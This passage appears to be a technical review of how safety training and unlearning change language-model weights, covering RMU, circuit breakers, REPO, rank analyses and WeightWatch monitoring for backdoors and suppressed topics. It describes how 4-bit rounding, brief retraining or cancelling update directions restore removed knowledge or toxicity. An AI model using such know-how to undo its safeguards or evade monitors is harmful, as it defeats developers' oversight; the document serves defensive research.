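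Absolute distance also grows with the size of the model. If every weight changes by the same amount, a model with four times as many weights moves twice as far. Llama-3.2-3B has about 2.6 times as many weights as the 1B version, so equal changes per weight would give 1.6 times the distance. Chen and colleagues found ratios of 1.6 to 1.7 for gradient ascent, with and without a retain term. The greater distance is therefore not evidence that the larger model changed more deeply.

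A distance for the whole model can also hide a large change in a small part of it. Chen and colleagues applied RMU to Qwen2.5-14B on hazardous cybersecurity questions, training only one MLP matrix in each of three layers. The distance was 26.3, or about 0.0002 per weight over the whole model. But the three matrices hold about 210 million weights, and those changed by about 0.0018 on average, about 80 times the average change in the TOFU experiment, which used the same method.

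### Distance and effect

Chen and colleagues also added random noise to every MLP weight of Qwen2.5-14B. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.002, close to RMU's average change in its three matrices, and moved the model by 202, which is 0.002 times the square root of the 10.2 billion MLP weights. Accuracy on the cybersecurity questions hardly changed, from 58.3% to 58.2%. RMU moved the model about an eighth as far but lowered accuracy to 47.9%, and it damaged general knowledge slightly less than the noise did. Training has more effect over a given distance because it moves the weights in directions that affect the loss, while noise moves them in billions of unrelated directions whose effects mostly cancel.

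Two models can behave identically even when their weights are far apart. For example, a network with one hidden neuron might compute 3·ReLU(2x). Doubling the first weight and halving the second gives 1.5·ReLU(4x), and both expressions equal 6·ReLU(x). The weights have moved from (2, 3) to (4, 1.5), a distance of 2.5, or 69% of their original norm. *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations* (2024) avoids this problem by comparing the products of weights along each path from input to output. This network has only one path, and its product is 6 before and after the change.

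Transformers allow similar rescalings. In Llama's MLP, two matrices process the input in parallel, and the layer multiplies their results together before applying a third matrix. Only one of the two parallel results passes through a nonlinear function, so doubling the other matrix and halving the third leaves the output unchanged.

Fine-tuning is unlikely to produce a large rescaling, because the loss stays constant along one and the gradient used by plain gradient descent therefore has no component in that direction. Adam adjusts each weight's gradient separately and can drift somewhat. The problem is more serious when comparing distances across model families. In the small network, lowering the first weight from 2 to 1.8 reduces every output by 10% at a distance of 0.2. If the weights had been (0.2, 30), the same reduction would have needed a change of only 0.02.

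### RMU beside output-level unlearning

These problems are smaller within one model. The table gives the distances that Chen and colleagues measured after unlearning 1%, 5% or 10% of TOFU. GradDiff is gradient ascent with a retain term, and the last row is for a model fine-tuned without the forget set.

| Method | 1B model: 1% | 5% | 10% | 3B model: 1% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.361 | 0.936 | 1.311 | 0.576 | 1.473 | 2.041 |
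| GradDiff | 0.314 | 0.614 | 0.773 | 0.503 | 1.046 | 1.257 |
| NPO | 0.353 | 0.819 | 1.065 | 1.032 | 2.024 | 2.559 |
| RMU | 0.284 | 0.749 | 1.264 | 0.877 | 2.272 | 3.082 |
| Retrained model | 2.781 | 2.975 | 3.255 | 4.760 | 4.994 | 5.282 |

With the smallest forget set, RMU moved the 1B model's weights less than any other method did. With the largest, it moved the 3B model's weights the most. The 3B results need some caution, because Chen and colleagues report lower averages for RMU and NPO than these values imply (1.49 instead of 2.08 for RMU). With either set of figures, a method that acts on activations doesn't necessarily move the weights further. The size of the forget set made more difference than the choice of loss, probably because a larger set also means more training steps.

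The prediction of a longer update was based on the smallest change to a single matrix that would satisfy each loss. Training doesn't minimize the size of the change, and it can build up a cancellation gradually over several layers. The table also doesn't include refusal training, so it doesn't show whether RMU moves a model further than refusal training does.

The retrained models are further from the original than any of the unlearned models are. Most of this distance is probably the ordinary difference between two fine-tuning runs, so it doesn't measure how far the weights must move to remove the facts. On the 1B model, leaving out ten times as much data raised the distance only from 2.8 to 3.3.

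### REPO, a method with larger edits

*Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* describes an activation-level method that did move models further than its output-level rivals. The method, REPO, uses the pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations that Lee and colleagues used for DPO. A small classifier reads each token's activation after the last transformer block and estimates whether the token comes from a toxic continuation. The classifier learns to get this right, while the language model learns to make it fail. The language model's loss is

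α · L_retain − (1 − α) · L_class,

where L_retain measures how far its next-token probabilities on non-toxic text have drifted from the original model's, L_class is the classifier's error, and α is a constant between 0 and 1. The model computes its next-token probabilities from these same activations. If toxic and non-toxic continuations have matching activations, the model must also continue them in the same way.

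The REPO paper compares the relative weight distance in each transformer block after REPO, DPO and NPO. All three methods changed later blocks more than earlier ones. REPO made substantially larger changes than the other two, especially from the middle blocks to the last. The paper attributes this to the classifier's position, which puts pressure directly on the final block.

Another possible explanation is REPO's higher learning rate, which alone could have produced much of the extra distance, since every method made the same number of passes through the data. REPO's rate was twice that of DPO and NPO on GPT-2 Small and five times theirs on GPT-2 Medium. On Gemma-2B it was five times DPO's and ten times NPO's. Comparing the methods at the same learning rate would help separate the two explanations.

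REPO's edits may also be larger than DPO's and still be small. For the 2,000 MLP neurons most aligned with toxicity, the key and value vectors had a cosine similarity close to 1 with their original values under all three methods, but the activations of the most toxic neurons changed much more under REPO than under the other two. The larger edits could therefore be mostly in attention or in other neurons, and change the input to the toxic neurons.

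The relearning test consisted of three training passes over ten toxic examples. The table shows average toxicity on prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, before and after this training. The original GPT-2 Medium scored 0.513, and the original Gemma-2B scored 0.486.

| Method | GPT-2 Medium: before | After | Rise | Gemma-2B: before | After | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REPO | 0.206 | 0.294 | 0.088 | 0.215 | 0.257 | 0.042 |
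| DPO | 0.224 | 0.357 | 0.133 | 0.244 | 0.304 | 0.060 |
| NPO | 0.230 | 0.377 | 0.147 | 0.439 | 0.461 | 0.022 |
| RMU | 0.363 | 0.463 | 0.100 | 0.356 | 0.579 | 0.223 |
| Circuit breakers | 0.332 | 0.678 | 0.346 | 0.412 | 0.402 | −0.010 |

REPO had the lowest toxicity after relearning on both models. On GPT-2 Medium, it also had the smallest rise. On Gemma-2B, toxicity rose less with NPO and circuit breakers, but those methods had hardly reduced it. REPO's advantage is weaker on prompts from the training distribution. On those prompts, GPT-2 Medium's toxicity scores rose by 0.053 with REPO, 0.056 with DPO and 0.059 with NPO, so REPO ended lower almost entirely because it had started lower. Further training on non-toxic text brought back very little toxicity with any of the three methods.

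The REPO paper compares circuit breakers and RMU with REPO only by their activations, and there appears to be no published weight distance for a circuit-breaker language model. On GPT-2 Medium, the learning rate was ten times higher for circuit breakers than for REPO, which weakly suggests that the circuit-breaker model may have moved further. Even if it did, ten toxic examples were enough to make it more toxic than the original model. These are too few models to show whether distance predicts resistance to relearning more generally.

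### Rounding the weights

Small updates have a practical weakness, because storing the weights less precisely can undo their effect. Language models usually store each weight in 16 bits, and developers often round the weights to 8 or 4 bits to save memory, which is called quantisation. In the simplest version, a block of weights has a step size

Δ = (largest absolute weight) / 2ᴺ⁻¹,

where N is the number of bits, and each weight moves to the nearest multiple of Δ. Ranjan, Kotevska and Polyzou (2026), in *Forgetting Only What Matters*, state the exact condition under which rounding hides a change to a weight: w₀/Δ and w₁/Δ must round to the same whole number.

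If the largest weight in a block is 0.08, the rounding step is 0.01 at 4 bits and 0.000625 at 8 bits. RMU changes weights in Llama-3.2-1B by 0.00002 on average, and a change that small alters a weight's rounded value only if it pushes the weight across a rounding boundary. For a weight at a random position, the chance of this is the change divided by the step, which is 0.2% at 4 bits and 3.2% at 8 bits. The rounded versions of the original and unlearned models therefore become almost identical, which *QUAIL* (2026), a paper on unlearning misinformation, calls bucket collapse.

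In 2024, Zhang and colleagues showed that this happens in practice. They used MUSE, an unlearning benchmark with two forget sets, BBC news articles and the Harry Potter novels. After unlearning with methods that had a retain term, models kept on average 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget. Rounding the weights to 4 bits raised this to 83%. The table shows how closely the models' continuations of Harry Potter passages matched the real text, on a scale from 0 to 100.

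| Model | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Gradient ascent, retain term on probabilities | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| NPO, retain term on probabilities | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |
| NPO, training on retain text | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |
| Gradient ascent, training on retain text | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
| Retrained without the novels | 14.3 | not reported | 13.6 |

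The retrained model's score did not rise, so rounding doesn't create the knowledge. Two rounding methods more elaborate than the simple one gave nearly the same results on the news articles.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference between 8 and 4 bits to the size of the rounding step, but the number of unchanged weights can't be the whole explanation. If their updates were about as small as RMU's on Llama-3.2-1B, the unlearning survived 8-bit rounding even though about 97% of the rounded weights were the same as they would have been without it. The few weights that do cross a rounding boundary move by a full step. Averaged over many weights, these jumps roughly equal the original update plus noise, and the noise is about four times as strong at 4 bits as at 8. The 4-bit noise may be enough to overwhelm the update.

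Recovering a behavior by rounding the safety-trained weights is stronger evidence that training didn't remove it than recovering it by subtracting the weight update. Rounding uses only the safety-trained weights, so they must still have contained the behavior.

Losses on activations gave no protection in this test. When Zhang and colleagues applied RMU to the Harry Potter novels, the text score fell to 14.2, then rose to 50.5 after 4-bit rounding. But RMU had also broken the model, lowering its score on questions about the retain set from 66.9 to 0, and rounding brought that score back to 41.8. Part of the recovery in the text score therefore comes from the model working again. RMU's update broke the model even though it was small enough for rounding to largely undo.

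As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues proposed making larger changes in fewer places. They raised the learning rate tenfold, to 10⁻⁴, and trained only the modules with the largest gradients on the forget set. For gradient ascent with a retain term on probabilities, this lowered the 4-bit model's Harry Potter score from 75.6 to 16.4. But its score on the retain set also fell, from 51.3 to 35.5, and the method was sensitive to its settings.

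Later work has mostly followed the same idea. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) attributes the problem to updates that are small and spread over all parameters, and uses LoRA instead. Ranjan and colleagues train only the layers where the gradient on the forget set is large compared with the gradient on the retain set. They report less recovery at 8 and 4 bits than with competing methods, but don't claim that this guarantees erasure. In *KUDA* (2026), forgetting produced by an activation-level method also largely survived 8-bit and 4-bit rounding on MUSE and on the hazardous-knowledge questions used for RMU, with some loss of general ability at 4 bits. Surviving rounding shows that an update is robust to that much noise, but a method that suppresses knowledge without removing it could also survive.

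*Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) concentrates the update most, changing only about 0.1% of the parameters. On the MUSE news articles, it improved the gap between retained and forgotten knowledge by up to 8% over the remedy from 2024. For the same total distance, the average change per changed weight is about 32 times as large as when the update is spread across all the weights. RMU's total distance of 0.769 on Llama-3.2-1B would then mean a change of about 0.0007 per changed weight, slightly more than the 8-bit step in the example above.

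## Whether the change is low-rank and confined to a few layers

Researchers who use circuit-breaker or RMU training choose beforehand which layers may change and whether to cap the rank of the change with LoRA. A low-rank or localized change is therefore a finding only if the training could have produced a higher-rank change or one spread across more layers.

### What the setups fix before training

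Zou and colleagues report which layers they used to train circuit breakers, but not the rank. Assogba and colleagues reimplemented the method with rank 16 and the original layers, 0 to 20. They trained for 500 steps instead of 150 because the harmful activations in their models took longer to move.

In Llama-3.1-8B, this setup covers 21 of the 32 layers, with seven matrices in each. The LoRA matrices hold about 27.5 million numbers, or 0.6% of the 4.6 billion weights they modify. Adding the update to the original weights changes nearly all 4.6 billion of them.

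RMU has the opposite design in that it trains few layers and does not cap the rank of the updates. Even in Chen and colleagues' narrower version on Qwen2.5-14B, each update could have had any rank up to 5,120.

| Setup | Loss at | Layers trained | Cap on rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers, Assogba and colleagues | layers 10 and 20 | 0 to 20, all linear layers | 16 |
| Circuit breakers for images and text, Zou and colleagues | layer 16 | 14 to 16 | LoRA, rank not given |
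| RMU, Li and colleagues | one layer, ℓ | ℓ − 2 to ℓ | none |
| RMU on Qwen2.5-14B, Chen and colleagues | one layer | three, one MLP matrix in each | none |

Circuit breakers don't need 21 layers to work. For the image-and-text version, Zou and colleagues trained only three layers of LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B, a model that answers questions about pictures. The success rate of 133 harmful requests with images fell from 77.4% to 2.3%, and from 91.0% to 14.3% when an attacker also optimised the image to provoke a harmful answer. Scores on two tests of ordinary image understanding changed by half a point or less. Zou and colleagues don't report results for the same model with more layers trained, so training more layers might still work better.

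The trained layers also need not be the ones where the change takes effect. Zou and colleagues gave the original and defended versions of Mistral-7B the opening words of a harmful reply and compared their activations. These diverged sharply from layer 10 onwards, the first layer where the loss applies, although training could also change layers 0 to 9. Those earlier layers may have hardly changed, or they may have changed slightly in ways that layer 10 builds on. Measuring the norm of the update in each layer would help show which happened.

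### What a cap of 16 rules out

A rank-16 update has at most 16 input directions. For any input x at right angles to all of them, ΔWx is zero, so W₁x equals W₀x. The matrices in Llama-3.1-8B take inputs of at least 4,096 numbers, so each defended matrix acts exactly like the original on a space of at least 4,080 dimensions. The update can also lower the matrix's rank by at most 16, so it can't delete a harmful computation that uses hundreds of directions in that matrix. The 147 updates together could do more, because each layer works on what the previous ones have already altered.

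The cap on rank also limits rerouting. Suppose the inputs to one matrix on harmful text span d dimensions. If ΔW has a rank below d, then ΔWx = 0 for some nonzero combination x of those inputs, so the old and new outputs for x are identical and have a cosine of 1. Making the new output orthogonal to the old one for every combination therefore requires a rank of at least d.

Real harmful texts are not arbitrary combinations, though. They have components in common, and a low-rank update can detect a shared component and add one long vector at right angles to the old output. Bringing the cosine down to 0.1 this way makes the activation about ten times as long, as in the earlier worked example.

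Zou and colleagues observed this kind of growth. On harmful text, activation norms at layer 20 rose dramatically, though in some examples those at layer 10 did not. Llama and Mistral rescale activations to a standard length before each module, so adding a long vector shrinks everything else in the activation. If training only added such a vector, the old content would still be present but faint. The norms alone can't confirm this, because training could also have cancelled the old content.

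A low rank doesn't guarantee a narrow effect either. Using the same rank and layer numbers, Assogba and colleagues got very different results on four models. On Gemma-2-9B, a score for following ordinary instructions fell from 81.1 to 35.0. On Llama-3.1-8B, that score held up, but the safety score rose only from 67.5 to 74.3, compared with gains of 29 to 33 points on the other three models. The learning rates also differed, so differences between the models may not fully explain the results.

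### What would count as a discovery

An effective rank of two or three in a circuit-breaker update capped at rank 16 would be a new finding, as would a low effective rank after training without a rank cap. Either result would need a baseline, such as the same model trained equally long on harmless text, because any fine-tuning might produce a low-rank update.

The papers that introduced circuit breakers and RMU measure answers and activations but give no singular values for their weight updates. RMU is the better one to examine because nothing limits the rank of its update. If the update mostly added the fixed random vector, its singular values should drop steeply after the first few. If it also cancelled the old activations, as RMU's loss requires, there should be a long tail of singular values corresponding to the directions that activations on hazardous text used to occupy. Anyone with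 the weights from before and after training could check this in minutes.

### How little refusal training needs

The evidence on rank is better for ordinary safety fine-tuning. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (Xue and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) compares full fine-tuning with LoRA on three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 7, 8 and 14 billion weights. These models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. They often become worse at reasoning after being taught to refuse, and this loss is known as the safety tax. Xue and Mirzasoleiman suspected that full fine-tuning changes more directions than refusal requires.

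Xue and Mirzasoleiman's suspicion drew on earlier work, including Jain and colleagues' study. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) had used pruning and low-rank modifications to look for the parts of a model that its safety depends on. Xue and Mirzasoleiman cite them for the finding that safety-critical weights tend to lie in a low-rank subspace. This finding concerns what an already safe model relies on, which may not match everything its safety training changed.

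Xue and Mirzasoleiman trained models on harmful requests paired with refusals. To measure safety, they asked each model 310 harmful questions and had another model classify the answers. They tested reasoning on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and programming. Full fine-tuning made the models much safer but worse at reasoning. LoRA made them similarly safe and kept their reasoning close to the original level, although the update to each MLP matrix was only rank one. Higher ranks did no better overall on the 14B model.

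They also measured the *stable rank* of the fully fine-tuned 14B model's updates:

stable rank = ‖ΔW‖² / σ₁²,

the total squared norm divided by the share of the strongest direction. A matrix with singular values 10, 1 and 0.5 has a stable rank of 101.25/100, or about 1.01. In most layers of the 14B model, the stable rank was between about 40 and 100. The strongest direction therefore held only 1% to 2.5% of the squared norm, and reaching 99% of it would take at least 40 to 99 directions. For comparison, a square matrix of random numbers with 5,120 rows, the width of this model, would have a stable rank of about 1,280. The safety update has far more structure than noise, but it isn't close to rank one.

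So a task can require only one direction per matrix even when unrestricted training uses dozens. Because a far simpler change produces similar refusals, the use of dozens of directions is not evidence that refusal training dismantles a complicated computation. For the same reason, a high-rank RMU update would be only weak evidence that the knowledge was removed.

The necessary change could also be confined to part of the model. LoRA worked as well on the MLP matrices alone as on the MLP and attention matrices together. Within the MLP, training only the *up projection*, one of the two matrices that process the input in parallel, was often as good as training all three matrices, and better on the programming tests. Training only the down projection, which produces the module's output, was clearly worse. Xue and Mirzasoleiman also tried training blocks of 16 of the model's 48 layers. Layers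 17 to 32 gave the best balance of safety and reasoning, and nearly matched the full set of layers. A rank-one update to 16 up projections takes about 300,000 numbers, or 0.002% of the model's weights.

"Rank one" describes the update to each matrix. With all the MLP matrices included, the 14B model receives 144 of these updates, and each can respond to a different direction. The safety test also used only plain requests, with no attempts to get around the refusal. Circuit breakers have to withstand such attempts, which may take more than rank-one updates.

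Xue and Mirzasoleiman then tested whether the update works through directions that the original weights already use. On the 14B model, with rank-four updates, they removed the part of each update that overlapped with the 64 strongest input and output directions of the original matrix. Safety fell, so the overlapping part had been contributing. Scaling up the remainder, mostly by 15% to 25%, made up for the loss, and reasoning on the mathematics and science tests was slightly better than with the unedited update. Most of the effect therefore doesn't depend on the strongest original directions. This agrees with Jain and colleagues' geometric findings and adds a measurement of how the model behaves when the update is changed.

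### Why spare rank can erase old computation

To explain the safety tax, Xue and Mirzasoleiman analysed a simplified model with a single matrix W and two tasks. The base task represents reasoning and has the solution W_b, while the new task represents safety and has the solution W_s. The inputs of the two tasks lie in subspaces at right angles to each other, apart from a little noise.

Full fine-tuning on the new task ends at W_s and erases W_b entirely, although the loss includes no base-task data. This happens because the new task's inputs contain noise, small random components in the base task's subspace, which W_b turns into unwanted output. Deleting W_b removes that output and minimizes the loss.

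With LoRA, the update first uses its rank to learn W_s. Any rank left over goes into deleting the strongest directions of W_b. If e directions are left over and D is the stable rank of W_b, the final loss on the base task is at most about

C · e / D,

where C is the loss of a model that always outputs zero. If safety needs one direction and the cap is 16, then e is 15. A base task with a stable rank of 118.5 loses at most about 13% of C. At a stable rank of 15.5 the bound is 97%, so almost nothing of the base task need survive.

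The result gives a reason why LoRA might favour suppression over removal. A tight cap on the update's rank leaves most of the old matrix in place, whereas unrestricted training can erase parts of it that the loss does not target. For circuit breakers, the cap that protects general abilities may also limit how much of the harmful computation training can remove.

The theory exaggerates the effect of full fine-tuning because it assumes that training continues until the loss can fall no further, and real safety training stops long before that. The fully fine-tuned reasoning models became worse at reasoning but did not lose the ability. LoRA, however, gave a poor balance between safety and usefulness on Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small model without long reasoning. Xue and Mirzasoleiman suggest that following instructions is a lower-dimensional ability than reasoning and so tolerates less spare rank,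 but this model was also much smaller than the others.

### No subspace reserved for safety

Some defences against harmful fine-tuning rely on the idea that safety training changes a model's weights along only a few directions, which can be found and protected. They extract a "safety subspace" from the difference between a safe model and its base version, then use it to restrict later updates. Ponkshe and colleagues tested whether such a subspace is specific to safety, using Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 2 7B, and Qwen2.5 models with about 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights.

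They built two candidate subspaces for each model. One came from the difference between the base model and its developer's aligned version, and the other from their own fine-tuning of the base model on safe responses only. They took the singular value decomposition of each matrix in the difference and kept the k strongest output directions, which form the columns of a matrix U_k. Multiplying a later update by

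P_k = U_k U_kᵀ

keeps the part of its output that lies in the candidate subspace. Multiplying by I − P_k, where I is the identity matrix, keeps the rest.

The later updates came from further training on either 20,000 mathematics problems or 4,000 harmful exchanges. For both updates, the share of squared norm inside the subspace rose in proportion to k, just as it did for random subspaces. If the subspace were specific to safety, the harmful update should have had a larger share there than the mathematical one.

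Behaviour varied more than the norm did. Keeping the part of an update along the strongest alignment directions generally had more effect than keeping an equally large part along random ones. It made the model better at mathematics with the mathematical update and more harmful with the harmful update. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that these directions strongly affect learning in general.

They then trained on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful exchanges. The table shows the results of keeping half of the possible output directions of the resulting update. Accuracy is the share of school-level mathematics problems solved, and harm is another language model's rating from 1 to 5.

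| Part of the update kept | 1.5B: accuracy | Harm | 3B: accuracy | Harm | 7B: accuracy | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 | 1.55 | 0.61 | 1.47 | 0.74 | 1.30 |
| Directions of a random matrix | 0.52 | 1.68 | 0.64 | 1.57 | 0.75 | 1.48 |
| Randomly chosen alignment directions | 0.53 | 1.63 | 0.64 | 1.62 | 0.76 | 1.46 |
| Strongest alignment directions | 0.55 | 1.80 | 0.65 | 1.69 | 0.75 | 1.60 |
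| All | 0.60 | 2.16 | 0.73 | 1.99 | 0.81 | 1.96 |

On the 1.5B model, the strongest alignment directions preserved about 62% of the gain in accuracy and 41% of the rise in harm. The directions of a random matrix preserved less of both, 38% and 21%, as the conclusion predicts. The 7B results fit the conclusion less well, because the strongest directions preserved more of the harm than random ones did but no more of the mathematical skill. This could reflect something specific to safety, or the small difference could be noise.

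Removing the candidate subspace, rather than keeping it, lowered harm and accuracy together. Removing the strongest alignment directions reduced accuracy more than removing random ones did, for a similar reduction in harm. The subspace was therefore a worse filter against harmful training than randomly chosen directions. Ponkshe and colleagues repeated the tests layer by layer and on a model whose safety training used only DPO, and reached the same conclusion.

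Perhaps safety has its own subspace somewhere else. To look for one, Ponkshe and colleagues compared pairs of updates directly. They took the output directions that hold a chosen share of each update's squared norm, k₁ of them for one update and k₂ for the other, and put them in the columns of Q₁ and Q₂. Their measure is

overlap = ‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂),

which is 0 for subspaces at right angles and 1 if one contains the other. Two random subspaces of d-dimensional space have an expected overlap of max(k₁, k₂)/d.

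Every pair of updates overlapped more than chance would predict, and the useful and harmful updates overlapped most. If there were a shared safety subspace, the harmful and alignment updates should have overlapped most, because they push safety in opposite directions. The comparison is not quite fair, because the useful and harmful updates both came from fine-tuning the same aligned model. But that doesn't explain the results with the safety-only models, where the useful update overlapped with the safety update more than the harmful update did.

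Ponkshe and colleagues found a similar pattern in activations. They ran 5,000 mathematical prompts and two sets of 5,000 harmful prompts through the models. In some cases, the mathematical prompts shared more of their leading activation directions with a harmful set than the two harmful sets shared with each other.

### How a compact update can use shared directions

A safety update can be low-rank even if no subspace is used only for safety. Rank is the number of independent directions the update uses, and other behaviors can depend on those same directions.

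The measurements also leave room for selectivity on the input side. P_k and the overlap measure both concern output directions, but Jain and colleagues found the selectivity of safety training in its input directions. In the earlier example with three output components, the safety update maps (x, y) to (0, 0, 0.5y), so it acts on the unsafe input (0, 1) and ignores the safe input (1, 0). Suppose that later training on mathematics adds an update that maps (x, y) to (0, 0, 0.5x):

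```
safety update = | 0  0   |     maths update = | 0    0 |
                | 0  0   |                    | 0    0 |
                | 0  0.5 |                    | 0.5  0 |
```

Both updates have rank one and write to the direction (0, 0, 1), so their overlap is 1. Projecting out that direction would delete both. Yet they respond to different components of the input, because their input directions are at right angles.

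The candidate subspaces were also large compared with a rank-one mechanism. Llama 3.2 1B has vectors of 2,048 numbers, so in its square matrices the smallest subspace, with 1% of the directions, had about 20 dimensions, and the next, with 25%, had 512. A single direction important to safety would be hard to detect among so many others. The study is therefore strong evidence against protecting safety by filtering output directions, but it doesn't show that safety training itself makes a complicated change.

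### Comparing activations to find what changed

A weight difference can show how many directions changed and in which layers, but not which subjects the change affected. To investigate that, Kassem, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving Your MNEME*, compared activations. Their method, MNEME, runs the same ordinary text through the original and modified models and looks for features that have become stronger or weaker.

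It uses a *crosscoder*, a small network that learns one set of features for two models. For each token, the crosscoder receives both models' activations at layer 14 and encodes them as a list z of about 100,000 numbers, nearly all of them zero. It then reconstructs each model's activation from the same list:

original activation ≈ zD₀, defended activation ≈ zD₁.

Each feature has one row in D₀ and one in D₁. If its row in D₁ is much shorter than its row in D₀, the feature contributes less to the defended model's activations. Training the crosscoder took about 200 million tokens of general text and did not require the data used for unlearning. Another language model then read the passages that activated each changed feature most strongly, described what they had in common and assigned the feature a subject.

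Kassem and colleagues applied this method to RMU on Zephyr-7B and two Llama models. They used the changed features to predict which subjects on MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, the models would do worse on after unlearning hazardous material. The predictions were between 92% and 98% accurate, compared with 47% for random guesses. So an update to three layers can have side effects across subjects, and comparing activations can identify side effects that a list of singular values would not.

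As unlearning became stronger, more rows became shorter, which Kassem and colleagues interpret as the suppression or removal of features from the original model. Like Li and colleagues' probes, the crosscoder reads only activations, so it can't be used to distinguish suppression from removal. Kassem and colleagues also found that further training on the texts that most strongly activated the changed features could partly reverse the side effects. Since that training supplied relevant text, the models may have relearned some of the material instead of recovering it.

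## What the strongest directions of the change reveal

The strongest singular directions of ΔW carry information about the training's subject, and finding them requires only the weights before and after training. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) used these directions to detect when a defended model was processing material it had been trained to suppress. In an RMU model, cancelling the same directions also restored much of the missing knowledge without further training.

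Zhong and Raghunathan meant WeightWatch mainly for finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a secret phrase in the prompt switches on. Someone checking a model for a backdoor usually has no examples of it, so they wanted a method that needs none. They then applied WeightWatch to circuit breakers, RMU and a third unlearning method.

### How the monitoring works

WeightWatch uses two matrices in each layer, the output matrix of the attention module and the down projection of the MLP. The model adds both results directly to the running activation. Zhong and Raghunathan take the singular value decomposition of each matrix's update and keep the 20 strongest output directions from each, which gives 40 per layer. They leave out the last three layers for numerical reasons, so a 32-layer model has 1,160 monitored directions. The method doesn't use the input directions, where Jain and colleagues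 found that safety training was selective.

WeightWatch computes the cosine between each direction and each token's activation. Zhong and Raghunathan first run the defended model on ordinary conversations and record the lowest and highest cosine for each direction as its normal range. They then flag a new input if any token's cosine with any direction lies more than 0.01 outside that direction's range.

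In the earlier example with three output components, the safety update has a single output direction, (0, 0, 1). The safe input's output, (1, 0, 0), has a cosine of 0 with that direction, and the unsafe input's output, (0, 1, 0.5), has a cosine of about 0.45. If all ordinary inputs resemble the safe one, the unsafe input's cosine falls far outside the normal range.

The range also limits the rate of false alarms. Among n ordinary inputs, the newest is as likely as any other to have the lowest or the highest cosine, so its chance of setting a new extreme is 2/n for one direction. For t directions, the chance is at most 2t/n. With 1,160 directions and the roughly 27,000 conversations used for each defended model, this upper limit is about 8.6%. The measured rates were much lower, probably because an unusual conversation tends to set extremes in many directions at once.

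Many of the 1,160 directions are meaningless for some models, because the decomposition returns arbitrary directions for any matrix that training left unchanged (ΔW = 0). Arditi and Chughtai (2024) note in *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* that the RMU code trains only the MLP's output weights. It trains them in three layers, so at most 60 of the directions can reflect what RMU changed. Circuit breakers spread their update over more layers, but LoRA limits the update's rank in each matrix.

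### Detection on three defended models

The third model was a Llama 2 7B that its developers had fine-tuned on altered facts to make it forget Harry Potter. This was ordinary fine-tuning, with a loss only on the output. For each model, Zhong and Raghunathan removed conversations about the suppressed topic from the ordinary text, then measured how often questions on that topic were flagged. The table shows the rates after the model had read the question and after it had also written an answer.

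| Defended model | Flagged after question | Flagged after answer | False positives, ordinary chat | False positives, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers, Llama 3 8B | 89.17% | 95.42% | 0.90% | 0.91% |
| Harry Potter unlearning, Llama 2 7B | 86.00% | 91.00% | 1.79% | 0.72% |
| RMU, Zephyr-7B | 34.17% | 36.21% | 0.74% | 0.72% |

Most of the detections came before the model had written anything, so they must reflect how it processed the question. Detections made while the model is writing are harder to interpret, because circuit-breaker and RMU models often write gibberish on suppressed topics, and gibberish could have unusual activations whatever its subject.

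The low rate for RMU may be due to how the method sets its normal range, which depends on the most extreme ordinary conversations. A few that come close to virology or hacking would widen the range enough to hide many hazardous questions. Zhong and Raghunathan saw a similar problem with one of their backdoored models. They flagged every answer for most types of backdoor, but only 67% of answers for one whose trigger words included "2024" and "OpenAI", which are common in ordinary chat. Common words were only part of the problem, since rarer trigger words raised the rate on prompts from 27% to 53% but the rate on answers only from 67% to 70%.

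In another test, Zhong and Raghunathan kept all topics in a set of 50,000 ordinary conversations and looked at which conversations produced the extreme cosines. "Harry Potter" appeared in 94 of the extreme transcripts for the Harry Potter model, compared with 2 for RMU and 4 for circuit breakers. "Virus" appeared in 30 for RMU, 18 for circuit breakers and 11 for the Harry Potter model. An auditor could get some idea of what a model was trained to forget without being told. The auditor would need to compare models, though, because a high count alone can mislead, as with "cooking", which appeared in 79 of the RMU transcripts.

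### Marking a topic without hiding it

The detections show that the update reveals the topic it was meant to remove, but not that the model still has the knowledge, because fine-tuning that suppresses nothing can also reveal its topic. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) decomposed updates to CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and found that most of their singular directions corresponded to the subject of the fine-tuning. After training on pictures of flowers, the top directions matched concepts such as "alpine flowers". *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) found that training on a narrow subject also biases a model's activations enough to identify the subject.

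The arithmetic of training explains part of this. For a single token, one step of plain gradient descent changes a matrix by

−η g xᵀ,

where x is the matrix's input, g is the gradient of the loss with respect to its output, and η is the learning rate. Zhong and Raghunathan point out that training repeatedly on one input gives a rank-one update whose input direction is that input. With many inputs, the input directions of ΔW are combinations of them, whatever the training was meant to teach. The output directions depend more on the loss. RMU's loss pulls the activations on all hazardous text towards the same fixed vector, so it should produce at least one strong output direction tied to that text.

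A control model trained on the same text, but without the behaviour of interest, would help separate the effects. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, trained such controls for backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B. They used the same kind of output directions as WeightWatch and estimated which words each direction made more likely in the model's final output. In 11 of 12 settings, the top ten words included one that named the hidden behaviour. They also searched for the trigger using the input side of the update, and it often ranked first or second. But it ranked just as high for a control model that had seen the trigger with normal answers, so that result showed only which prompts the training had used.

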